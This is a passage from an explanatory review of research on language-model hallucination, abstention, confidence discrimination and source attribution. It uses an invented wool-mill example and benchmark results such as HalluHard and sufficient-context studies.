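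Anthropic's researchers warned that this explanation was incomplete. They had to push the features far beyond their ordinary strength to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the same concern on the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2. Pushing the unknown-entity feature as hard as the original study did raised abstention on unfamiliar names from 33% to 79%, but setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. A broader measure, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names, had a larger effect. Copying its value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention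 in a Llama model, but only 27% in Gemma. Familiarity therefore seems to affect abstention, but these single features explain little of it. Che and Li didn't test Claude, so Anthropic's larger circuit may hold up better.

Other follow-ups found that a model can answer a question even when its internal states clearly signal that the question has no answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, perfectly separated real from invented entities using Gemma 2's hidden states, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of their questions about the invented ones. Strengthening the pattern that best separated the two kinds of entity made the model invent more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on five reasoning models to tell solvable from unsolvable maths problems. By the end of the reasoning,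 the probes mostly reached over 80% accuracy, but the models declined only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems.

A model's recognition of a name is also a poor guide to whether its answers about that person are right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Simple measures of how concentrated a model's activity was, taken before it wrote anything, separated famous from invented names with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. But under strict grading, that model described none of 42 famous athletes fully correctly, and the largest described 19. These measures were little use for telling right from wrong answers about those athletes. Semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.87 at best. In 2,520 answers, a third of them about invented athletes, the models declined to answer twice and hedged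 once.

Fame alone doesn't explain the errors either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions with several scientists as candidate answers, and found fewer hallucinations when the wrong candidate was more famous. In one GPT setting, the rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The errors seem to come from associations between a person and a particular institution, award or field. That would fit the Karpathy case, since he and the paper in that case are both strongly associated with deep learning.

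### What weak discrimination costs

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, rather than by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly. If so, better calibration won't remove this limit on discrimination.

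One paper reviewed studies in which AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71 and almost perfect calibration. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the right answers were still lost, and the loss fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

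The 5% target is less strict than it sounds because it counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Out of 100 questions, the system in the simulation releases 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so its selective risk is about 12%. To lower the selective risk itself to 5%, the system would have to discard about 97% of its right answers under the distributions that Yona and colleagues assumed, because some wrong answers have confidence close to the maximum.

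That last figure depends heavily on the shape of the assumed distributions, which AUROC doesn't capture. The graded confidence in the first table of ten drafted answers also had an AUROC of 0.71. There, removing three of the four errors meant losing a third of the right answers, whereas removing the same fraction of errors in the simulation means losing nearly half. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers plot the whole trade-off between errors and lost answers instead of reporting AUROC alone.

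### Whether the gap is permanent

Confidence scores have separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly in these measurements, but the results don't establish a lasting limit. AUROC depends on the method used to extract confidence as well as on the model, so a better method might score higher on the same answers. The figures that Yona and colleagues cite also come from older models: the open models in Farquhar and colleagues' study, GPT-4 on medical questions and GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

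*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* kept Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and trained a separate selector, an adapted copy of the model, on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong. The AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.65 to 0.79 on NQ-Open, which was not used in training, so the lower figures were not the best that model could achieve.

The improvement still wasn't enough on NQ-Open. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector scored slightly worse on average than a system that never answered. Grading accounts for some of this, since correcting a sample of the labels moved the average score from −0.012 to −0.004, still below zero. (How such filters compare with training the model itself to abstain is a separate question.)

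Meyer and colleagues' 0.956 doesn't bear much on the conjecture, because Yona and colleagues' argument concerns obscure facts and TriviaQA mostly covers well-known ones. It looks like a stronger counterexample because Yona and colleagues had described 0.95 as far above any method reported for knowledge-intensive tasks. The result would count against the conjecture if it held for a few thousand questions about rare entities. Alves and Vermeersch's 0.88 doesn't bear much on the conjecture either, because the answers were nearly always in the passage.

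Yona and colleagues offer other evidence for a lasting limit. Probes for truthfulness generalise poorly, models produce some false answers with high confidence, and training that got models to report deliberate violations didn't get them to report hallucinations. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view, that models do represent truth internally and researchers need better probes to find it, but they doubt it because it would require one representation of truth that covers every rare fact. Abstention may not need such a representation, because a system could tell its right answers from its wrong ones well if the network's activity differed between recalling a fact and guessing one. The familiarity experiments found a difference of this kind for names, though nobody has yet shown an equally clear one for individual facts.

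The case for a limit is stronger for false statements that a model learned thoroughly. If the training text repeated a falsehood as often and as consistently as it repeated true statements, the network may process both in the same way, and then no signal taken from the model can separate them. It is unclear how common such errors are. In Meyer and colleagues' small sample, 6 of the 17 errors persisted through every repetition, but a different signal might have detected some of those. Faithful uncertainty, the remedy Yona and colleagues propose, doesn't catch these errors, because a model that consistently gives a false answer would state it without a hedge. Catching them takes evidence from outside the model. Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide when to look for that evidence, but for these errors a high confidence score would wrongly suggest that no check is needed.

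## Four kinds of claim and the tests that separate them

When a system compares a model's claims with outside evidence, "supported" and "unsupported" are not the only possible results, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a user asks what happened to Harrow Mill, a wool mill, and supplies two documents. A newspaper reports that the mill closed on 13 March 1931. The mill's register lists 212 workers in January of that year and none in April. The model replies that the mill closed on 13 March 1931, that the jobs were gone by April, that falling wool prices forced the closure, and that the owner, who left no papers, had secretly wanted to sell. These are four atomic claims, statements that make sense alone and can be judged separately. The newspaper and the register are the evidence set, the material used to judge the claims.

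Four questions, in this order, sort the claims:

1. Could any evidence that the system might obtain bear on the claim? If not, it is unverifiable. The owner's secret wish belongs here, assuming he confided in nobody.
2. Does an identifiable and adequate source in the evidence set state the claim? If so, it is a supported fact, like the closing date.
3. Does the claim follow from the evidence, certainly or very probably, by an inference that someone could write out? If so, it is a conclusion. The register names everyone on the payroll and names nobody in April, so the jobs had gone by then.
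4. Does the evidence leave the claim open as a possible answer or explanation that further evidence could test? If so, it is a hypothesis. Falling wool prices would explain the closure, and the mill's accounts might show whether they caused it.

If evidence states or implies a claim, the claim is verifiable. A system can therefore check its documents first and test for verifiability only when they don't settle the claim.

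Some claims fit none of the four classes. "Harrow Mill closed in 1935" is contradicted because it is incompatible with the evidence. The system should correct or delete it, or give both dates with their sources if a second newspaper supports 1935. "The mill employed 340 people in 1920" has no basis. An archive could settle it, but neither document supports the number, and it wouldn't explain anything they record. The documents don't mention wool prices either, but a fall in prices would explain something they do record. A claim with no basis may still be true, since the model may remember it correctly. The system should look for a source and, if it finds none, leave the claim out or say that it comes from the model's memory.

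### Why the classes are not levels of confidence

The four classes describe how a claim relates to the evidence, and they don't rank claims by probability. Suppose the newspaper gets one date in ten wrong, while the register is 97% likely to be complete. The supported date is then about 90% likely to be right, and the conclusion at least 97%. An unverifiable claim can be more probable than either. For example, few people would doubt that the owner thought about the mill on the night before it closed, though nobody can check.

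*Knowledization* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence, the availability of a source, and whether that source supports a particular claim. A correct claim may lack support, and a well-documented origin doesn't make a claim true. A claim's class also changes with the evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) treats "not enough information" as a property of a claim and its evidence together, since one set of documents may settle a claim that another leaves open. If somebody found company accounts attributing the closure to wool prices, the hypothesis would become a supported fact, even for a historian who had already thought it 95% likely.

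One objection is that only probability matters for action. The threshold rule for answering uses the probability of being right and how bad an error would be, so a 90% probability counts the same whether it comes from a newspaper or from an inference. This is correct for somebody who has a reliable probability and must act at once.

But people can often check a claim before they act on it, and they can use its class to decide what to check. For the closing date, they can look at the newspaper or find a second one. For the lost jobs, they can ask whether the register was complete. They need new evidence to test the wool-price hypothesis, and no search will help them verify the owner's secret wish.

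Whether a claim can be checked can change the best decision even when two claims are equally probable. Suppose the hypothesis and the unverifiable claim are both 60% likely to be true. With a penalty of three points for an error, as in the earlier example, the system should withhold both. But if a day of searching an archive would settle the hypothesis, the system could search first and assert it only if it proved true. That would earn 0.6 points on average, before deducting points for the effort of searching. No search could settle the unverifiable claim, so the system should still withhold it.

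A reader can also open the newspaper, but can't inspect the "90%" that a model reports, which may be badly inflated. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) that readers rarely have time to audit every claim, and that labels for different kinds of support would show them which claims to check most carefully. They propose such labels but haven't tested them on readers. Even if the labels work, they don't replace a probability, because a reader who can't check anything still needs to know how likely the claim is.

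### How existing schemes divide claims

Research on automated fact-checking commonly uses three labels. In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia and altering many of them. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

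"Supported" here covers both supported facts and conclusions. About 17% of the claims required evidence from several sentences, such as the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the US. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another gives that county's rank. "Not enough information" is even broader. It covers hypotheses, unverifiable claims, claims with no basis and some claims that are very probably false. The annotators had a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled "not enough information" because people can hold two nationalities.

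A program can also learn this label for the wrong reason. Qiu and colleagues trained a classifier on scientific claims in which every "not enough information" example had a placeholder instead of evidence. It labelled new examples with the placeholder perfectly, but recognised none of 54 examples with related evidence that human annotators had confirmed was insufficient. Training on related but insufficient passages found by keyword search raised the share it recognised to 69%. For Harrow Mill, such a passage might be an article about falling wool prices that never mentions the mill.

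*Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI, 2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish intelligence information from assumptions and judgments. Assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments are conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. In the Harrow Mill case, the completeness of the register is an assumption and the loss of the jobs is a judgment. Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it, explain what would follow if it were wrong, and name signs that would change their judgment. The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that estimate, and bars analysts from putting both in the same sentence. It doesn't separate conclusions from hypotheses as classes, though analysts should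 consider alternative hypotheses. They also shouldn't avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, which would be a form of excessive refusal.

The classification in *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) comes closest to the four classes. Its design for systems that retrieve documents gives each statement one of three statuses. A base fact has direct support from an accepted source, a derived fact follows from base facts by declared rules and carries a proof that a program can check, and everything else is a hypothesis. Only new evidence or a valid derivation can promote a hypothesis, so no similarity score or model prediction is enough. Wang and Wu prove that every certified statement is true if the sources are correct and the rules are sound, but the design guarantees neither condition. The paper presents theorems and a design but does not report measurements of a working system.

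The rules in PAGR are also stricter than everyday inference. They can't use the absence of something as a premise, so the lack of names in April couldn't support the conclusion that the jobs had gone unless somebody first entered "no workers in April" as a base fact. A conclusion that is very probable but not certain would remain a hypothesis unless a declared rule covered it.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system for AI agents that use tools such as email search. NabaOS sorts claims into six categories. Four are based on the sources of knowledge recognised by Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy: perception, inference, comparison and testimony. In NabaOS, perception becomes the direct output of a tool and testimony becomes an outside source. Basu added absence, which comes from the later philosopher Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, and "ungrounded", which isn't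 a source of knowledge. "Alice sent you 3 emails" is direct output if the search returned three, whereas "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference.

The software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call, and the model can't forge these receipts. The model tags each of its claims with a category, and a program compares the tagged claims with the receipts. For an inference, the program checks only that the premises exist, not that the claim follows from them. It would therefore accept both the lost jobs and the wool-price explanation as inferences, and wouldn't separate a conclusion from a hypothesis.

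The table shows how these four schemes would probably label the claims about Harrow Mill.

| Claim | FEVER | ICD 203 | PAGR | NabaOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mill closed on 13 March 1931 | supported | information | base | testimony |
| The jobs had gone by April | supported | judgment | derived, if the rules allow it | inference |
| Falling wool prices forced the closure | not enough information | judgment | hypothesis | inference |
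| The owner had secretly wished to sell | not enough information | assumption or judgment | hypothesis | ungrounded |

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. He reports that it caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. However, the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%, which is inconsistent with the overall figure of 91%. NabaOS caught 82% of inferences presented as fact, a task that depends partly on the model tagging its own output accurately. Ungrounded claims were right 71% of the time, so deleting them all would remove many true statements. That figure is hard to interpret, because Basu also describes these claims as opinions with no ground truth.

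*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) labels each claim by applying a series of rules to its scores and using the first rule that matches. A claim is "speculative" if its evidence score is below 0.05, "contested" if it has some evidence but low coherence, and "outdated" if its freshness score is too low. Otherwise it is "stable", "probable" or "uncertain", depending mainly on its evidence and confidence scores. Readers can use these labels to spot old or conflicting evidence, but not to tell whether a source stated the claim or the model inferred it.

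Ozturk and Aydiner's negative results show how hard it is to compute support. They scored 105 constructed claims by how many words each shared with its evidence. Contradicted claims averaged 0.89, higher than the 0.78 for supported ones, because a false claim can differ from the truth by a single date or number. For example, "Harrow Mill closed on 13 March 1935" differs from the true statement only in the year.

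They also built a detector that compared numbers, dates, names and negations. It caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test. On model-generated answers, it caught only 19 of 59 with invented content and wrongly flagged 34 of 137 clean ones. A broader version, which also flagged claims the evidence didn't address, caught 33 but wrongly flagged 46. Ozturk and Aydiner, who work for the organisation that develops the system, report no completed test of the labels and no study of whether people would agree with them.

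### How far people agree on the labels

If two careful people often give the same claim different labels, a program can't reliably get the label right either. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

Agreement is high when people compare a claim with one short quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether quotations supported 70 clinical claims fully, partly or not at all, and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for each pair of raters. Kappa was lower, at 0.68, for Thorne and colleagues' annotators, who had to find the evidence in Wikipedia themselves. Five of them judged each of about 7,500 claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators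 judged whether evidence supported each of 261 claims. They agreed on 78% of them, for a kappa of 0.50.

These values are only roughly comparable, because kappa depends on how common each label is. Qiu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 94% of their examples, more than any pair in *Verifiable by Construction*, yet their kappa was only 0.73. About nine in ten of their examples shared one label, so the agreement expected by chance was 79%. Basu reports a kappa of 0.87 among three annotators, but they labelled synthetic scenarios with planted errors, which are probably easier to classify than real answers.

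People also disagree about what counts as unverifiable. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators relabelled turns from existing dialogue datasets. Of the turns whose labels changed, 87% (52 turns) went from verifiable to unverifiable. Eighteen of these consisted mainly of opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The other 34 contained unsupported or contradicted factual claims, many of which evidence could presumably settle.

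Some disagreement comes from the material rather than from careless annotators. *VeriTrail* (2025) let annotators say when they were unsure. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for the 56% of claims that no annotator reported being unsure about, and lower for the rest. Some disagreements came from reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence.

Judging whole documents is harder still. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 humanities postgraduates score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems against criteria from ICD 203. A single rater's total score had a reliability of 0.37, where 1 is perfect, which counts as poor. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61. Single raters' reliability was poor to fair on the individual criteria, including whether a report separated information from judgments. Professional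 analysts might do better, though real problems would also be harder.

None of these studies measured how well people separate supported facts from conclusions, and the boundary may be hard to define. If a text says that a cat sat on a mat, the claim that an animal sat there needs the premise that cats are animals. Sarkar and colleagues point out that almost any inference can be described as needing an unstated premise, so a strict annotator could call nearly every paraphrase a conclusion. They propose testing which distinctions annotators can make reliably and readers find useful, then keeping the smallest set that passes.

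## Supported facts

A claim counts as a supported fact if the model names a source, the source contains a passage that states the claim, and the source is adequate for that kind of claim. The closing date of Harrow Mill qualifies if the model cites the newspaper report that gives it. "Local records show that it closed in 1931" doesn't qualify, because it names no specific source. The mill's register can't support the date either, because it lists workers and doesn't mention the closure. The register is adequate evidence of who was on the payroll, but a remark in its margin about wool prices would be weak evidence of why the mill closed.

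*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) formally defines the first two conditions under the name "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). The system has to supply *P*, one or more parts of a body of material, such as a paragraph of a web page. A sentence *s*, interpreted as of a stated time, is attributable to *P* if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

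The test applies to a sentence's meaning in its conversation. If a user has asked about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A sentence whose meaning is unclear fails without being checked against the source. Rashkin and colleagues calculate the attributable share from the interpretable answers only, so it can be higher than the share of all answers that pass. In one test, a small, early Google model gave interpretable answers to 43% of 200 questions, and 83% of those were attributable, so only about 36% of all its answers passed.

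AIS covers more than supported facts. The passage about Harrison gives his date of birth and the album's release date but not his age. The age meets AIS because a reader can work it out from those dates, but that makes it a conclusion rather than a supported fact. AIS also covers claims that rest on inadequate sources, because Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures.

### Attributed, true and known

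A claim attributed to a source may still be false, and even if it is true, the model may not "know" it. Here, a model knows a claim if it reliably gives the right answer without any documents.

A model that accurately copies a mill's closing date from a newspaper makes an attributed claim, but the claim is false if the newspaper misprinted the date. If the date is right, the claim is attributed and true, though the model had not learned it before reading the newspaper. A model that names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* from memory makes a true claim that it had already learned, but the claim is not attributed. A lucky guess at a stranger's birthday is true but neither attributed nor based on anything the model had learned.

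Attribution, truth and knowledge need separate tests. Comparing the claim with the passage tests attribution, comparing it with better evidence tests truth, and asking the question repeatedly without documents tests knowledge. A benchmark that compares answers with reference answers tests only truth, so it can mark a model wrong for following a document that disagrees with the reference answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports some apparent errors of this kind.

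### Wrong, outdated and conflicting sources

A faithful quotation from a wrong source passes the AIS test. The model can limit the harm from such errors by naming the source in the sentence. "The newspaper reported that the mill closed on 13 March" is true even if the date is a misprint. But readers may take this wording as mere courtesy to the source, so a model with a specific reason to doubt the newspaper should state that reason.

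Outdated pages are harder to notice. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of how many food allergens US labels must declare. The number has been nine since 2023, when sesame was added. A page from 2022 supports "in 2022 there were eight" but not "there are eight", which is why AIS fixes a time for the sentence. If the page has no date, the model and the reader may both miss the problem.

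One experiment found little harm from old pages. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let six models search a copy of Wikipedia from either 2025 or 2018. Average accuracy on answerable questions was 71.4% with the 2025 copy and 71.1% with the 2018 copy. Probably few of the questions depended on recent changes, so we can infer little from this result about questions like the one on allergens.

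When two sources conflict, attribution can't settle the matter. If one newspaper gives 1931 for the closure and another gives 1935, each date is attributable to its own source. Joren and colleagues would class the two reports together as insufficient for an answer, because they contradict each other. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use a harsher rule for scientific claims. Their system breaks a claim into conditions and compares each one with the evidence, sentence by sentence. If one sentence supports a condition and another contradicts it, the contradiction wins, because they consider it worse to affirm a false claim than to reject a true one. (Text that does neither counts as missing evidence, not as weak support.)

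That caution makes sense for a claim that a treatment works. For the mill, a system that cautious would reject both dates, although one of them is probably right. The system can still report that the two newspapers disagree, since that is a supported fact.

### Citations that don't contain the claim

A citation can also lead to a real document that doesn't state what the model claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". In fact, the test's designers wanted questions whose answers don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

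HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. After the model under test answers, another model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. The model under test has to cite sources for its factual claims, except on coding questions. An automatic judge then extracts individual claims, searches for the cited sources, and reads the full text of web pages and PDFs where it is available. It checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. The "hallucination rate" is the share of extracted, checkable claims that fail either check. A true claim with the wrong citation therefore counts against the model, because the rate measures missing support rather than falsehood.

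The table shows the results for research questions. The middle column comes from subtracting the share of bad references from the total.

| Model | Reference wrong or not found | Reference sound, but claim not borne out | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
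| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved the number of real sources that didn't support the claim for Opus, but barely reduced it for GPT-5.2-thinking. Fan and colleagues think the difference may come from the kinds of source each model chose. GPT more often cited research papers, which are mostly PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link, while Opus cited more encyclopedias. Opus may therefore have done better partly because it cited pages it could read.

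Averaged over all four subjects, search lowered the rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. For coding, the rate is the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, import or function call. Search didn't help GPT on legal questions, where its rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

In the three subjects that required citations, the rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later. Each reply is based on the whole conversation so far, including any invented references, so a model's own earlier answers shouldn't count as sources.

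These figures have a sizeable margin of error. On a sample of just over 120 claims, the judge agreed with the human consensus 97% of the time about references and 88% about content. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### When the passages are not enough

A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. Rashtchian and Juan use the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains mistyped addresses and deleted pages is relevant but doesn't answer the question, while one that places the room at CERN is enough to answer it.

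Joren and colleagues define a context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if some answer to *Q* is plausible given the information in *C*. The context must also supply the links between facts. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille does. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. Labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

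They also used these 115 examples to test how models answer. People had judged the passages sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
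| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

With insufficient passages, the models declined at least half the questions, but many of the answers they gave were wrong. Gemini's selective risk was 81%, compared with 15% when the passages were sufficient. For GPT-4o it was 40%, compared with 13%. The samples are small, the two groups contain different questions, and the models are from 2024. Even so, the errors with sufficient passages show that better search alone wouldn't have prevented all the wrong answers.

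Giving a model documents can also make it less likely to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues report that Gemini declined 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them, though GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same research, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% when the documents were insufficient. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because questions for which a search finds too little information are likely to be harder than average.

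Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many right answers. On three standard benchmarks, the strongest models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or had learned all but one piece, which the passage supplied. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was right half the time. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model to predict errors from both the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy among the answers given by up to 10% in some settings, but it made no difference for Gemma on one of the benchmarks.

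Another remedy is to search repeatedly for sufficient context before answering. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that does this after breaking a complex question into parts. The approach suits questions whose answers are spread over several company files, but more searching can make things worse when a question has no answer.

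### Searching too much

Xie and colleagues define over-searching as a model continuing to search when this can't improve its reply. They tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The others had answers nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or missing information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Each model answered with and without a tool that allowed up to ten Wikipedia searches.

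Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of replies that appropriately withheld a definite answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues describe these changes as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss in relative terms, which correspond to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

Most of the average loss comes from Hermes3-3B, one of the smallest models, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search. The other eight models average 52.7% before search and 50.2% after, a loss of 2.5 points, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. (The nine individual results without search average 53.6%, not the 54.7% that Xie and colleagues report.) For most of these models, search made answers considerably better and abstention slightly worse.

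OpenAI's o4-mini gained most of its accuracy from the first search, and its accuracy levelled off after about seven. Its abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse as the search limit rose to 19.

One likely reason is that people seldom write down that something is unknown. For the unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. The six models in this analysis abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every retrieved document indicated this, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer. These groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap. Xie and colleagues also added ten artificial documents per question describing the problem with it. This raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool ranked the added documents too low.

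Instructions worked better. Showing the models a few examples of appropriate abstention raised the abstention rate to 63.4%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what share of the questions a system receives in actual use have no answer.

### Facts recalled without a source

A model that names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* from memory cites nothing. Whether such a claim has support is disputed.

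On the strict view, a claim without a source is unsupported. AIS is based on this view, since its first condition is that the system supplies *P*. The best argument for it is that readers should be able to inspect the support. Remembered and invented facts look the same to a reader, and a model's internal confidence signals separate them only imperfectly. Memory also seems to fail where errors are hardest to notice. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models declined more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. They suggest that obscure items appear in the training text enough to encourage a guess but not enough to get it right.

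The other view is that reliable memory is enough support. Fan and colleagues lean this way in their definition of hallucination, because they count a claim as grounded if either the documents or the model's stored knowledge supports it. The best argument for this view is based on track records. People trust a newspaper because it has usually been right, and they can test a model in the same way. If a model correctly answers 99 of every 100 questions about who wrote famous novels, its next answer of that kind has better support than many web pages. Requiring a source for everything would also make models refuse many questions they should answer, including some that Joren and colleagues' models answered correctly from memory when the passages were insufficient.

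Fan and colleagues accept stored knowledge in principle but ask for citations because outsiders can't easily check what was in the training data. If the judge can find the cited source and verify the passage, they take this as evidence that the model drew on that document. The inference is weak in both directions. A model may produce a suitable reference for something it learned elsewhere. It may also cite the wrong source for a fact it did learn, so a failed citation leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

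The main problem with the track-record argument is that a model's track record covers a class of questions, while the reader wants to know about one claim. A reader who doubts a model's memory has only its average accuracy to go on, whereas a newspaper report can be checked against the original documents or a second paper. It may also be unclear which average applies. For example, a model's accuracy on famous novels is weak evidence of its accuracy on a forgotten novel from the same decade.

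There is good reason to reserve the label "supported fact" for claims with a source, but not to withhold every other claim. A well-tested memory can meet the correctness threshold, so a model can answer "Jane Austen" in conversation without a caveat. If the user is preparing a legal filing or checking a drug dose, the model should say that it is answering from memory and look for a source.

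## Conclusions drawn from the evidence

Sometimes no single document answers a question, but a model can work out the answer from several. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer is a conclusion because the model needs both documents to reach it.

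This conclusion is deductive, meaning it must be true if its premises are. An inductive conclusion is only probable, even when its premises are true. A doctor may infer pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on a chest X-ray, but a biopsy that finds a tumour could overturn the diagnosis. New facts can overturn a valid deduction only by showing that a premise was false.

In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit entailment, which only paraphrases the text, from implied entailment, which takes an extra step such as logical reasoning or world knowledge. In one of their examples, Diane asks whether Sophie would like to go to a party, and Sophie replies, "I am too tired." It is explicit that Sophie claims to be tired, and implied that she would prefer not to go. They define an entailed statement as definitely correct given the text, but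 Sophie's preference is only probable, since she may badly want to go. Their implied class therefore mixes deductive and inductive conclusions.

A well-presented conclusion shows its premises, the inference from them and any assumption the inference needs. In the coup example, the model should cite both documents and state the assumption that Kinshasa was already the capital in 2004. If a conclusion is inductive, the wording should also show that it is only probable.

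### Supported, contradicted or unknown

Logic offers an exact version of these distinctions. Let *E* be the evidence set and *c* a claim. Then

- *c* is supported if *E* derives *c*;
- *c* is contradicted if *E* derives not-*c*;
- *c* is unknown if *E* derives neither.

"Derives" means that the claim follows from the evidence by accepted rules of inference. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, apply these labels to claims about where objects are in a scene. Some claims follow only from two premises together. For example, if a plant is left of a cabinet and the cabinet is left of a television, the plant is left of the television. Zhang and Lu label a claim contradicted only if something in the evidence is incompatible with it, so a missing fact doesn't make a claim false.

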